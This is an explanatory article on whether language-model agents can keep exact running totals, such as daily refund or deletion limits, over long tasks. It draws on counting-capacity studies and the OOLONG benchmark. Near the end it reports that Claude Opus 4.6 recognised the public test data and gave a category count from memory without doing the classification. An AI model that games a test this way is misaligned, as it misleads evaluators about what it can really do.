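# How reliably language models keep running totals over long agent tasks

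## What a running total is and how an agent can know it

A running total is a count or sum of all the events of some kind so far, and it changes each time a new one happens. A shop's till, for example, keeps a running total of the day's sales. Anyone who has the last figure can update it by adding the newest sale, without going back over the earlier ones.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now also work as agents that issue refunds, send messages and delete files on someone's behalf, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Each action may be small and permitted, but whether the next one is permitted can depend on how many came before. The total therefore has to be tracked, and often only the model is in a position to report it. How reliably it can do so depends partly on arithmetic and at least as much on memory, which in turn depends on how agents work.

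### The agent loop

Anthropic, which makes Claude, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is any software it can request, such as a payment system, a mail server or a command that deletes a file. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) presents the loop as a short algorithm, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the main example. The agent's software assembles a text and sends it to the model. The model returns a reply, which may include a tool call, the name of a tool and the values to run it with. The software, not the model, runs the call, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, and the user sees that reply.

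When a customer's complaint calls for a refund, the model replies with a call to the refund tool that gives an order number and an amount. The software makes the payment and adds a line of confirmation to the text for the next round.

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens that go into one call are the model's context, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can read at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the rest. The user's messages, the model's replies and tool results all count towards this limit. The trajectory is the full ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results in one task. When a trajectory grows too long for the window, the software replaces the history with a shorter summary or selection, which is called compaction. Agents often keep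 the whole trajectory in storage, as Tirmazi and colleagues point out, but later calls to the model carry only the compacted version. The record of a refund can therefore be in storage but missing from the context when the model decides on the next refund.

The model retains nothing of the task between calls, so it has no internal counter that increases when a payment goes through. On each turn, it must read or calculate the total from its context, or get it from a tool.

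### A limit of $500 a day

Suppose a refund agent may pay out at most $500 a day without a person's approval, and each refund is $90. Five refunds total $450, and a sixth brings the total to $540, which is over the limit even though no single refund looks large.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a sample rule that lets an agent with the username "refund-agent" process a refund when the amount is less than $500. If the agent processed sixty refunds of $90, each would pass the rule, even though the total would be $5,400. AWS wrote the rule in Cedar, a language for permissions. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Cedar evaluates one request at a time and gives the same request the same answer regardless of what happened before. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* lists conditions on earlier events in a session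 among the things that plain Cedar cannot express. Dogwood is AWS's extension of Cedar to cover those conditions.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe nearly the same situation in *Compositional Policy Violations*. Their agent buys office supplies under two limits, $100 for a single purchase and $250 for the day, and makes three purchases of $90. Each purchase is within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second. They argue that better checks on individual steps would not help, because no single step determines whether the agent has broken the daily limit. Their example is also constructed, but the argument does not need logs to support it. The sixth refund request is identical to the first except for the order number and the customer's name, so a rule based only on the size of the request has to treat them alike.

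Other actions are also limited by their total. Google lets a paying Workspace account send 2,000 Gmail messages a day, and message 2,001 may be as harmless as the others. An agent that tidies a shared drive might be allowed to delete 100 files without asking. If it works in batches of 30, the fourth batch brings the total to 120, which is over the limit.

### Different totals from one log

The question "How much has the agent done so far?" has several correct answers. Here are the day's first five refunds, with the customers' names.

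| Refund | Customer | Count | Sum | Distinct customers | Remaining allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ames | 1 | $90 | 1 | $410 |
| 2 | Baker | 2 | $180 | 2 | $320 |
| 3 | Ames | 3 | $270 | 2 | $230 |
| 4 | Cole | 4 | $360 | 3 | $140 |
| 5 | Baker | 5 | $450 | 3 | $50 |

The count is the number of events, and the sum is the total of their amounts. Here the sum is always 90 times the count, so either can be calculated from the other, but only until a refund of a different size arrives. If the fifth refund had been $50, the count would still be 5, but the sum would be $410.

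The number of distinct customers measures how many people the refunds have reached. It is harder to maintain than a sum, which can be updated from the old sum and the new amount. Updating a distinct count requires the list of names, because the figure "3" does not show whether Baker has appeared before. InfoQ reports that Dogwood has separate operators for counting events, counting distinct values and adding up amounts. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns against confusing the first two. A rule that requires two approvals by counting events does not check whether they came from different people. For email, Google sets separate daily limits on total recipients (10,000) and unique recipients (3,000), and it counts 5 messages to the same 10 addresses as 50 total recipients but 10 unique ones.

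The remaining allowance is the limit minus the sum. It adds no information for anyone who knows the limit, but some systems keep the total in this form, counting down. The payments company Adyen treats a daily card limit of €50 as a balance and subtracts each authorised payment from it (*How are transaction limits calculated and applied to payment events?*). Similarly, Anthropic says that two of its models receive a line after every tool call such as 35,000 tokens used out of 200,000, with 165,000 remaining. Stating both figures is sensible because a bare number is easy to misread. An agent that took "$50" for the amount spent, when it was the amount left, would see room for five more refunds.

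Every total also has a scope, such as a day or a session. Stripe, another payments company, resets its daily spending limits at midnight UTC, while Google applies its limits over a rolling 24 hours. A refund agent could therefore pay $450 shortly before midnight and another $450 shortly after under Stripe's scheme, but not under Google's. The totals in AWS's rules cover a single session, so an agent that runs two sessions in a day could reach $450 in each. Harder questions come up when a refund fails halfway or goes out twice, but the log above contains only refunds that went through once.

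### Recounting, carrying and looking up

The amount of the t-th refund is x_t, and the true total after it is S_t. An agent can arrive at S_t in three ways.

Recounting means working out the total afresh from the events still visible in the context:

S_t = x_1 + x_2 + … + x_t

To do this, the model needs every qualifying event in its context. It must pick out those events, count each one once and add the amounts correctly. Typical mistakes are missing an event, counting one twice or including one that doesn't belong. Software can make these mistakes too. Kurady and colleagues want monitoring software to recompute totals from the original records, but they concede that it may count the same insurance loss twice under two claim numbers, misjudge whether a date near the start or end of a period falls inside it, or miss that several accounts belong to one customer.

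Recounting also takes more work as the log grows. An agent that recounts after every event reads 1 record, then 2, then 3, for a total of n(n+1)/2 records after n events. That is 21 for six refunds and 5,050 for a hundred. But an error in one recount need not affect the next, although a confusing record may well cause the same error again. Once compaction has removed some of the events, even a perfect recount gives the wrong total.

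Carrying means taking the last stated total and adding the newest event to it:

S_t = S_(t−1) + x_t

This asks much less of the model on each turn: one earlier figure, one new amount, one addition. A hundred refunds need a hundred additions. The weakness is that each total inherits the mistakes of the one before. If e_i is the error that the model introduces at step i, the figure it states after t steps is

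S_t + e_1 + e_2 + … + e_t

and an early error stays in the total until something corrects it or another error happens to cancel it. Suppose that the model forgets to add the fourth refund. Its stated totals run $90, $180, $270, $270, $360, and then the sixth request appears to bring the day to $450. The agent pays, and the true total is $540. The additions at the fifth and sixth steps were both correct. With recounting, the agent might have overlooked the same refund at the same moment and paid just as wrongly, but on the next request it would have had a fresh chance to notice.

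Looking up means reading the total from a record outside the model, usually through a tool call. The model no longer has to do the adding, but it still has to make the call, ask for the right total over the right period, and use the number that comes back. The record also has to be complete and up to date. Stripe warns that a card payment may take up to 30 seconds to appear in the aggregate spending figure. With a similar delay, an agent that looked up its total straight after the fifth refund might read $360 and conclude that a sixth would bring it to $450. Looking up typically fails by returning a number that is accurate for a different time or scope.

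In practice, agents combine these methods. Anthropic describes a version of Claude that plays Pokémon over thousands of game steps and keeps tallies in notes outside its context, such as having spent the last 1,234 steps training in one area. When the software clears the context, the model reads the notes and continues. The model looks up each total in its notes, but it calculated that total by adding to an earlier one, so any earlier mistake carries forward. Anthropic calls these tallies precise but gives no measurement of their accuracy. A ledger that software updates directly from the payments would not contain the model's addition mistakes, even if the model reads it the same way.

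### When the total has to be exact

Before it pays refund t, the agent has to check whether S_(t−1) + x_t, the total already paid plus the proposed refund, is at most $500. If it checks only the total already paid, it will find $450 on the sixth request, see that this is under $500, and pay.

The closer the true total is to the limit, the more exact the model's total must be. The second refund brings the true total to $180, so the model would have to overstate it by more than $320 before the agent stopped wrongly. The fifth brings it to $50 below the limit, where counting one earlier refund twice is enough to make the agent ask for approval it doesn't need. The sixth brings it to $40 over the limit, and missing one earlier refund is enough to make the agent pay without the required approval. Neither error would have changed any of the first four decisions.

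An agent that is allowed 2,000 messages and has sent about 300 doesn't need to know whether the exact count is 290 or 310. At about 1,990, the same uncertainty means it could have 20 messages left or none. Near the limit, the wording of the rule also matters. AWS's sample budget blocks any transfer that would bring the total to 3,000 or more, so it blocks a third transfer of 1,000, which a rule of "at most 3,000" would allow.

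The agent can stay in this zone for a long time. After it declines the sixth refund, the total stays at $450, and every further request for $90 that day leaves the same gap of $40. A busy agent may make five decisions on its way up to the limit and thirty more just below it. Suppose it recounts each time, and each recount has an independent 2% chance of missing a refund. The chance that at least one of the thirty recounts misses a refund is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. These numbers are made up, and real errors are unlikely to be independent. Still, an error rate that sounds acceptable for a single decision may be too high over a day of decisions.

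## Counting repeated items in a single reading

The simplest recount is to count a row of identical entries. Language models do this almost perfectly up to some length and then fail, typically after a few dozen items, while a person with a pencil can count thousands. The evidence comes from proofs and controlled counting tasks, not from logs of real refunds or deletions.

### Why counting is hard for a transformer

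Most language models are transformers, networks that turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and run the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from other tokens into each token's vector by taking an average, with weights that add up to 1. One pass through the stack produces one token of the reply.

An attention layer averages over its inputs, which preserves proportions but loses totals. Suppose one log reads "refund, refund, message" and another contains those three entries twice over. Both are two-thirds refunds, although the counts are 2 and 4. A layer with no information about position produces the same output for both, as Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* Knowing the log's length helps, because multiplying it by the proportion gives the count, but the conversion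 has to be precise. In one of their constructions, the last token attends only to its own copies, so each of c copies gets a weight of 1/c, and the network must recover c from that weight. The weights for 50 and 51 copies differ by about 0.0004, while those for 500 and 501 differ by only about 0.000004.

Long runs of the same token cause a related problem. According to Dai and Fan's *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026), Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) traced counting and copying errors to "representational collapse", in which the vectors for different inputs become too similar to tell apart.

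The number of layers can also limit counting. Counting fifty items by adding one for each takes fifty additions in sequence. *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) argues that a network with N layers can perform at most N such operations in sequence, so a counter that goes up layer by layer can reach only about N, or a fixed multiple of it. This limit applies only to counting one item at a time. A network that tallies all the items at once through attention may need only one layer, if it can compute precisely enough.

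Training can also limit how high a model counts. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) trained transformers of one, two and four layers, mostly on sequences with counts up to 50, and tested them on counts from 51 to 100. In one version of the experiment, the training data also listed the numbers up to 100 in order. Several networks trained this way counted perfectly up to 50, but all of them scored 0% on higher counts, although they could continue the list from 50 to 51.

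Results improved when each sequence began from a random starting number, and a four-layer network with rotary position embeddings, one of several schemes for encoding each token's position, reached 99% on the longer sequences. The same network failed when the test sequences were four times as long as the training ones. Rotary embeddings also failed at counting modulo 10, where two other schemes scored 100%. Older recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and update a stored state, generalized almost perfectly with a single layer. Transformers have no such built-in counter, so they depend on a position scheme that happens to suit the task.

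### What the theorems assume

The main results of Yehudai and colleagues relate the vocabulary size, m, to the length of each token's vector, d. If d is at least m, every token in the vocabulary can have its own coordinate. Averaging the vectors then produces a histogram, from which a one-layer network can read the exact count for inputs of any length. If m is at least 2d, the vectors must overlap, and this method's error on some inputs of length n grows at least as fast as √n. The 1/c construction still works when vectors overlap, but the part of the network that converts 1/c into c has to grow in proportion to n.

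They also prove a bound for networks of any depth. For a sequence of N + 1 tokens, some input gives an error of at least

N/2 − (H K_1 K_2)^L R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

where L is the number of layers, H is the number of attention heads per layer, R limits the length of the token vectors, and K_1 and K_2 limit how much a layer can magnify small differences. The proof uses N copies of one token followed by a query token. The right answer is about N if the query matches the copies and about zero if it doesn't. With many tokens and few dimensions, two of the vectors must lie close together. A network with limited magnification treats that pair almost alike, so it is wrong by about N/2 on one of the two inputs.

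For a model of realistic size, this guarantee is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and vectors of length 4,000, m^(1/d) − 1 is about 0.003, so the subtracted term is roughly 350 times its numerator. Even if the numerator were only 1, the theorem would guarantee an error only once N passed about 700. With dozens of layers, the numerator could be very large.

Their experiments on small models are consistent with the theory. They gave counting questions to four pretrained models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and required an immediate answer. Errors grew with length in all four, but much less in the two whose training emphasized code, mathematics or synthetic logic. They left testing models above 100 billion parameters to future work.

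*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Kozachinskiy et al., 2025) proves that, with the right weights, a transformer can compute any counting property built from polynomial inequalities, such as whether the square of the number of refunds exceeds the number of messages. Training may never find those weights, so this doesn't contradict the failures that Chang and Bisk observed.

Deployed models can also write out intermediate steps, which most of these proofs leave aside. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) summarizes theoretical work showing that a transformer can in principle solve serial problems that are hard in one pass by using its own output as memory. That work also doesn't establish what a commercial model has learned. Dai and Fan conclude that no existing theorem predicts or rules out counting at any particular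 length in the models people use, so they measured it.

### Measuring counting capacity

The model must count how many times "a" occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and return a single integer. The sequence starts with one item and grows by one each time, to at most 3,000. The model gets one attempt at each length, with no tools and at most 8,192 output tokens. Only the exact count is marked correct.

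Counting capacity is the longest sequence that a model counts exactly more often than not. The first wrong answer would be a poor measure of it, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model gave a correct answer at some longer length. Dai and Fan instead fit two success rates to the whole record, p_1 up to some length and p_2 beyond it, with p_1 above one half and p_2 below. Suppose a record covers n lengths, and a cut after the k-th leaves c_1 right answers before it and c_2 after. The score of that cut is its log-likelihood:

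ℓ(k) = c_1 ln p_1 + (k − c_1) ln(1 − p_1) + c_2 ln p_2 + (n − k − c_2) ln(1 − p_2)

with p_1 = c_1/k and p_2 = c_2/(n − k). The cut with the highest score is the capacity, but only if two rates beat a single rate by more than ln n.

Suppose a model counts every length up to 50 correctly except 31, then gets only one of the next ten right, at 54. The best cut is still at 50, where p_1 is 0.98 and p_2 is 0.10, because the error at 31 and the lucky answer at 54 have little effect on the fit. Using two rates instead of one raises the log-likelihood by about 19, well above the required ln 60 (about 4.1).

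### What 205 models did

Dai and Fan tested 205 models, many of them with reasoning both on and off. In 256 of the 296 measurements, wrong answers set a clear limit on how many items the model could count. In most of the others, the model ran out of output tokens first, so the result is only a lower bound. Among the clear cases, the median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627, from Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, Grok 4.6 reached 226, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96 with reasoning on.

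Progress has been slow and uneven. The median count rose from 35 for models released in 2023 (only four) to 56 for those released in 2026, while their median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 counted to 618, Opus 4.7 to 158 and Opus 4.8 to 133. The number of layers doesn't explain the differences either. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and counted to 32 when run locally, while Gemma 4 26B has 30 layers and counted to 75.

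Accuracy falls abruptly as the number of items grows. Over five repeat runs, Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time up to 313 items and at most 20% of the time from 345 items onward. Across the ten models rescanned in this way, the drop typically spanned a range of item counts equal to about a tenth of the model's capacity. This makes the problem easy to miss in testing, since a model that makes no errors on logs of 80 entries may already be close to its limit.

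The measured capacity varies from run to run. Five full runs of Gemini 3.7 Flash gave capacities of 290, 370, 346, 386 and 394. Because runs can differ by 20 to 30%, Dai and Fan draw no conclusions from gaps of that size between models.

Wrong answers past the boundary follow patterns. Some differ from the true count by a fixed amount, usually one to five items but sometimes exactly 50 or 100. Others are a round number that the model repeats whatever the true count is. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors past the boundary. Asked for the count in words, it wrote "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297. Asked for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 attempts, at lengths up to 479.

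So the hundred was already missing before the model wrote its final answer, although this model reasons first and may have lost it then. This is a bad error for an agent with a limit. An agent that had sent 297 of a permitted 300 messages, but believed it had sent 197, would expect to have 103 left instead of 3.

### Changing the symbol or the separator

A counter that treated items as abstract units would work equally well for any symbol. In practice, the surface of the text matters a good deal. These are some of the capacities that Dai and Fan measured when they changed the item or the mark between items:

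| Model | "a" with commas | "α" with commas | "a" with spaces | "a" with section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 101 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 12 | 8 | 11 | 10 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. For example, changing the separator cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity by almost 90% but did not affect Gemini 3.7 Flash. The number of tokens per item explains only about 1% of the variation within a model.

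Across 16 models and 11 such encodings, the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variance in capacity (on a log scale), and the encoding for 6%. The rest came from noise and from interactions between particular models and encodings. These shares depend on how much the models differ. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% and the encoding for 30%. Capacity measured with commas is therefore a fair guide to which models count further, but it doesn't reliably predict how far a given model can count in a log with a different layout.

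### Reasoning costs more and usually adds nothing

In reasoning mode, a model writes intermediate working before it answers. Many models let the user switch this mode on or off, and Dai and Fan compared the two settings in 77 pairs of measurements where token counts confirmed that the switch worked. With reasoning on, the models used a median of 224 times as many output tokens, but the median change in capacity was zero.

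With reasoning, counting capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. The largest gains came from several DeepSeek models, which counted to between 10 and 15 without reasoning and to at least 70 with reasoning and a larger token budget. In 16 of the 77 pairs of runs with and without reasoning, the reasoning run hit the output limit before it made enough errors to establish its capacity. Dai and Fan repeated those 16 runs with four times the budget, and the median change across all pairs rose from 0 to 1 item. Ten of the repeated runs still gave only a lower limit on capacity.

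They also read 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer, and classified them with help from a language model. In 434 of these, the final number didn't follow from the visible working. In 247, the model copied out the sequence or wrote a numbered list, then counted its own text instead of the original. One numbered list reached 1,000 before the model wrote that it still had to count the actual string.

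Correct answers could be just as disconnected from the written count. One model stopped counting at 93, wrote that it would settle on 198, and was correct. Visible reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, and some companies show only a summary of it. Still, a long, careful-looking count in a trace is poor evidence that the final total is correct.

### Landmarks

Dai and Fan attribute the lack of improvement to the absence of landmarks. A landmark is a distinctive piece of text, such as an order number, that a model can tie a partial total to. Suppose a model has counted part of a row of a's and written "40 so far". To go on, it has to find the forty-first a, but all the a's look the same, so it has to count the first forty again. In a refund log, the note could read "40 so far, up to order 7731". The model could then search for order 7731 and continue from the next line.

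If this is right, models should get much further on long tasks whose steps are distinguishable. Two of the three models tested did. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of 89, followed chains of about 300 links of the form "this word points to that word". GPT-5.6 Terra, with a capacity of 115, took a simple four-state machine through 320 steps with 97% accuracy. In a task that applied a list of additions and subtractions to a starting value, both models reached the test's maximum of 320 updates without collapsing. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed that task at 276 updates, below its counting capacity of 352, so distinguishable steps don't guarantee a higher limit.

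In another test, models had to track four objects through a series of swaps. Turning reasoning on lengthened the series that 12 of 13 models could handle, by a median factor of 4.6. The corresponding factor for counting was 1.07. All the swaps are written in the text, so a model can reread them and rebuild the current state.

The account explains copying less well. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the sequence into a tool call without counting it. Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 identical items exactly, five times its counting capacity, before it began to duplicate material. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 before it began to leave out blocks of 50 to 200 items. Dai and Fan argue that a copying model can return to the source at every token it writes. But the items in the source are still indistinguishable, so something besides landmarks must be keeping the copy aligned with the source.

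### Where the count gets lost

Commercial models don't expose their internal states, so Dai and Fan examined six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. At several layers, they fitted a formula that estimates the true count from a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, and tested it on counts they had held back. Within the range that a model counts reliably, the rounded estimate was exactly right 69 to 96% of the time at the model's best layer, which was usually an early one. By the last layer they examined, the rate had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points.

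Beyond the boundary, the early estimate still rose with the true count, by 0.3 to 0.5 per extra item in five models and by only 0.06 in the sixth. At the last layer, the estimate fell as the true count rose in all six models. The early layers therefore contain some information about the size of the count that doesn't reach the answer.

Models may not use the counts that researchers can read from their internal states, so Dai and Fan also edited those states. Changing the readable count at the final token almost never changed the answer. Shifting it at every item in the middle layers changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 for every 1 they shifted the count. In another experiment, they replaced the states of the last eight to twelve items with states from a sequence of a different length. Three models then continued from the transplanted count, and did so exactly in 10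 of 13, 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases.

Dai and Fan compare their results with three other studies of the internal counter. In *Repeated-token counting reveals a dissociation between representations and outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) found that Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models hold nearly exact counts internally, but a late block of the network overwrites them. In *From early encoding to late suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when models count characters. In *Understanding counting mechanisms in large language and vision-language models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) identified a counter that updates with each item and uses separators as a shortcut. This could help explain why changing the separator impairs counting so much.

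Better access to a model's internal state seems unlikely to recover the right total for long sequences, even though the first two studies might suggest that the total is present there. Beyond the boundary, Dai and Fan's estimates were exactly right at most 11% of the time at any depth, less often than the models' own answers. Better access to the early layers might recover the rough size of a long count, but an agent near its limit needs the exact figure.

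### The link with longer tasks

Counting a's is an artificial task, but counting capacity may be related to performance on real work. Dai and Fan screened 66 benchmarks for a connection and found the strongest with time horizon, a measure published by the research organization METR. Time horizon estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Across 24 models, counting capacity and time horizon correlated at 0.74 after controlling for general capability. The correlation remained significant after correcting for the number of benchmarks screened (p < 0.004).

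It is less clear whether capacity helps predict the horizon. Adding it to a general capability index raised the share of variance explained from 0.81 to 0.90 for companies left out of the fit, but resampling the models gave a 95% interval for the gain of −0.24 to 0.30.

No tested mechanism explains why silent counting would be related to the length of agents' tasks. The relationship is odd because agents usually write things down as they work. Dai and Fan suggest that a model has to reread its notes and combine them in one pass at each step, which would limit how much written material it can use. Some of their own data point the other way. Over three Claude Opus releases, counting capacity fell from 622 to 133 while scores rose on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles. They say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for agent work.

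### From rows of letters to agent logs

A refund log is full of landmarks, such as order numbers, names and dates. If the landmark account is correct, a model that works through such a log line by line isn't limited by its counting capacity, and the zero median for reasoning doesn't apply. The chains and swaps are the best available evidence for this, but they are synthetic tasks, and Dai and Fan did not test logs with order numbers.

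Landmarks don't help if an agent ignores them and puts a figure straight into a tool call without any working, as it may when filling in a field for the number of refunds so far. The agent must then rely on what it can count in one pass, and varied text seems to make that harder. When Dai and Fan mixed the target item with other items and required an immediate answer, the six open-weight models' accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts the same models handled well in uniform rows. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before it answers, did only slightly worse with mixed items on a similar task. It counted to 326 with the target scattered among other digits, compared with 352 in a plain row.

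The counting results apply most directly to logs that repeat the same entry, like rows of identical letters. An agent that deletes files in bulk may get the same confirmation each time, and one that keeps checking whether a job has finished may collect hundreds of identical replies. Five refunds are well within the capacity of almost every model tested, but 100 deletions are twice the median capacity and 2,000 emails are more than three times the maximum. An agent that copied several hundred identical entries into a tool call could also pass on the wrong number without any error message. Dai and Fan note that a tool can avoid this by taking a reference to the stored data instead of a fresh copy.

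Agents also have to do other tasks while they count. When Claude Sonnet 5 had to follow a chain of links while counting, its average capacity fell from 95 to 63. Most of the other combinations that Dai and Fan repeated had no clear effect beyond that of a control task, so the drop may occur only with certain pairs of tasks.

This would be easy to test directly by giving a model the same log of identical refunds with and without order numbers, and asking for the count with reasoning on and off. If the landmark account is right, the order numbers should help a great deal with reasoning on and very little with it off. If they made no difference in either case, counting capacity would be a much more serious limit for agents than Dai and Fan's explanation implies.

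## Adding up records scattered through a long context

In a real log, refunds of different amounts are scattered among complaints, order details, policy documents and failed calls. To recompute a total from such a log, an agent has to find each refund and add up the amounts. The evidence on how well models do this comes from controlled tests and simulated workplaces, not from logs of real refunds or deletions.

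### The four operations of a recount

A recount of the day's refunds has four parts:

1. Find every record that might be a refund.
2. Decide whether it qualifies, for example whether it falls on the right day.
3. Read its amount.
4. Add the amounts.

A mistake in any of these makes the total wrong, but the size of the error varies. Missing a $90 refund makes the total $90 too low, and misreading $90 as $900 makes it $810 too high. If the agent only needs the number of refunds, it doesn't have to read the amounts.

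Suppose the log contains 200 refunds of $90, which come to $18,000, and the model has a 2% chance of missing each one. On average, it misses 4 refunds and its total is $360 short. It gets the total right only if it misses none, and the chance of that is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%.

Finding one fact is far more forgiving. If a customer asks whether the agent has refunded order 7731, the model needs a single record, and at the same miss rate it finds that record 98% of the time. If the log mentions the refund in three places, any one of them will do. A recount needs all 200 records, and its miss rate has to be much lower to give the same reliability:

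| Chance of missing each refund | Average shortfall | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $360 | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | $90 | 37% |
| 0.1% | $18 | 82% |
| 0.01% | $1.80 | 98% |

These figures assume that the misses are independent. If a model tends to overlook whole groups of records, such as all those in one long tool result, it will get the exact total more often, but its wrong totals will be further off, and the average shortfall will stay the same.

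### OOLONG

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can answer questions about a whole collection of records. Its synthetic part uses ten public datasets of texts that people had already sorted into categories, such as text messages by whether they are spam, news headlines by topic, and film reviews by whether they are positive or negative. Each long document joins many of these texts and includes a date and user ID for each one, but not its category. At 128,000 tokens, a document holds more than 3,000 short questions or a little over 300 film reviews.

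The simplest questions are about counts, such as which category is most common or how many texts it contains. User questions cover only the texts from particular user IDs. Timeline questions are about how the mix of categories changed after a date or between months. A refund agent has a similar task when it computes the total for one customer or one day.

Bertsch and colleagues wanted each text to be easy to classify on its own, so they dropped any that two weaker models both misclassified. This removed less than 1% of each set.

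The realistic part uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have counted the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and these counts serve as the correct answers. One episode is about 55,000 tokens long, and the longest inputs join 24 episodes. The players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it much later or revise what happened, so a model that counted every mention would get the wrong number.

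OOLONG scores answers such as a category or a date as all or nothing. A numerical answer y′ scores 0.75^|y − y′|, where y is the true answer, so an answer that is off by one gets 0.75 and one that is off by ten gets about 0.06. A model that was off by two on every numerical question would still score 56% on them. The OOLONG score therefore doesn't measure how often a model gets a total exactly right, which is what matters to an agent close to its limit.

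These are some of the scores on the synthetic part, out of 100:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

Bertsch and colleagues tested 15 models at 128,000 tokens, and only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 50. On the realistic part of the test, its score fell from 64.7 with one episode to 54.1 with three, and GPT-5's fell from 58.7 to 36.5.

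To find out which operation caused the trouble, they repeated the synthetic test with the correct category written beside each text, so the model only had to find the relevant texts and count them. Four models improved by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains were not consistently larger for longer documents. This suggests that misclassification explains little of the decline. The experiment doesn't separate finding from counting, though, and models struggle to count even a plain row of far fewer than 3,000 items.

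Search didn't solve the problem of finding the records either. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool, the ability to run code and up to five steps to use them. On the *Critical Role* questions, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts directly. A search that returns only the best few matches suits a question about one spell, but an accurate count also has to include relevant records that match the query poorly.

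### Running out of output

A careful recount takes many tokens. A model that writes a ten-token note on the category of each of 3,000 texts needs 30,000 tokens for one pass, before it checks anything. Several models tested in OOLONG used up their whole output allowance without giving an answer.

DeepSeek-R1 outperformed GPT-5 nano on the *Critical Role* questions but did worse than guessing on the synthetic ones. Of 2,400 sampled DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces, 56% contained no answer and 27% included back-and-forth about whether the task was feasible. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned nothing for 64% of the synthetic questions at 256,000 tokens, although its context window could hold four times as much text. Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of them.

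This complicates the argument about landmarks, because dates and user IDs can help a model keep its place only if it has room to write. With GPT-5 nano, a higher reasoning setting improved scores on short documents but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model labels every text only when it has enough room to do so.

GPT-5.2 often declined to answer. At 256,000 tokens it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right. GPT-5 therefore gave more correct answers overall, but it also answered about 46% of all the questions wrong, compared with about 15% for GPT-5.2. OOLONG gives no credit for declining. An agent about to pay a refund might be better off with GPT-5.2, provided it looks up the total or asks a person when the model declines.

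### How far the scores have moved in 2026

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 of the synthetic OOLONG questions at 128,000 tokens. The model scored 64% when it read the document directly. That is about 18 points above GPT-5 and roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro, but with only 50 questions the margin of error is around 13 points either way. The best models now score above 50%, but a model that reads thousands of records and answers unaided is still often wrong.

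The same model scored higher, from 70% to 86%, inside agent software that let it search, split up or reread the document. A simple coding agent that could run scripts over the records scored highest and cost less than a third as much per question as direct reading. Pham and colleagues note that OOLONG suits this approach because a program can have each record classified separately and then combine the results.

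Longer documents are harder still. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on one of the OOLONG sets at lengths up to a million tokens. Without tools, its score dropped steeply beyond 65,000 tokens and fell below 20 on the longest documents. Ehrlich and Blackman work for a company that was promoting its own agent, which looks better when the plain model scores low.

Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes recognized the test data. In one run it matched all 3,182 questions in a document to the public dataset they came from, and reported the exact number in one category without classifying any of them. The researchers discarded the runs in which they saw this. They had no reasoning to inspect for the plain model, so its scores may include some remembered answers. Scores on public data may therefore overstate how well a model would do with private records whose answers have not been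 published, such as a company's refund log.

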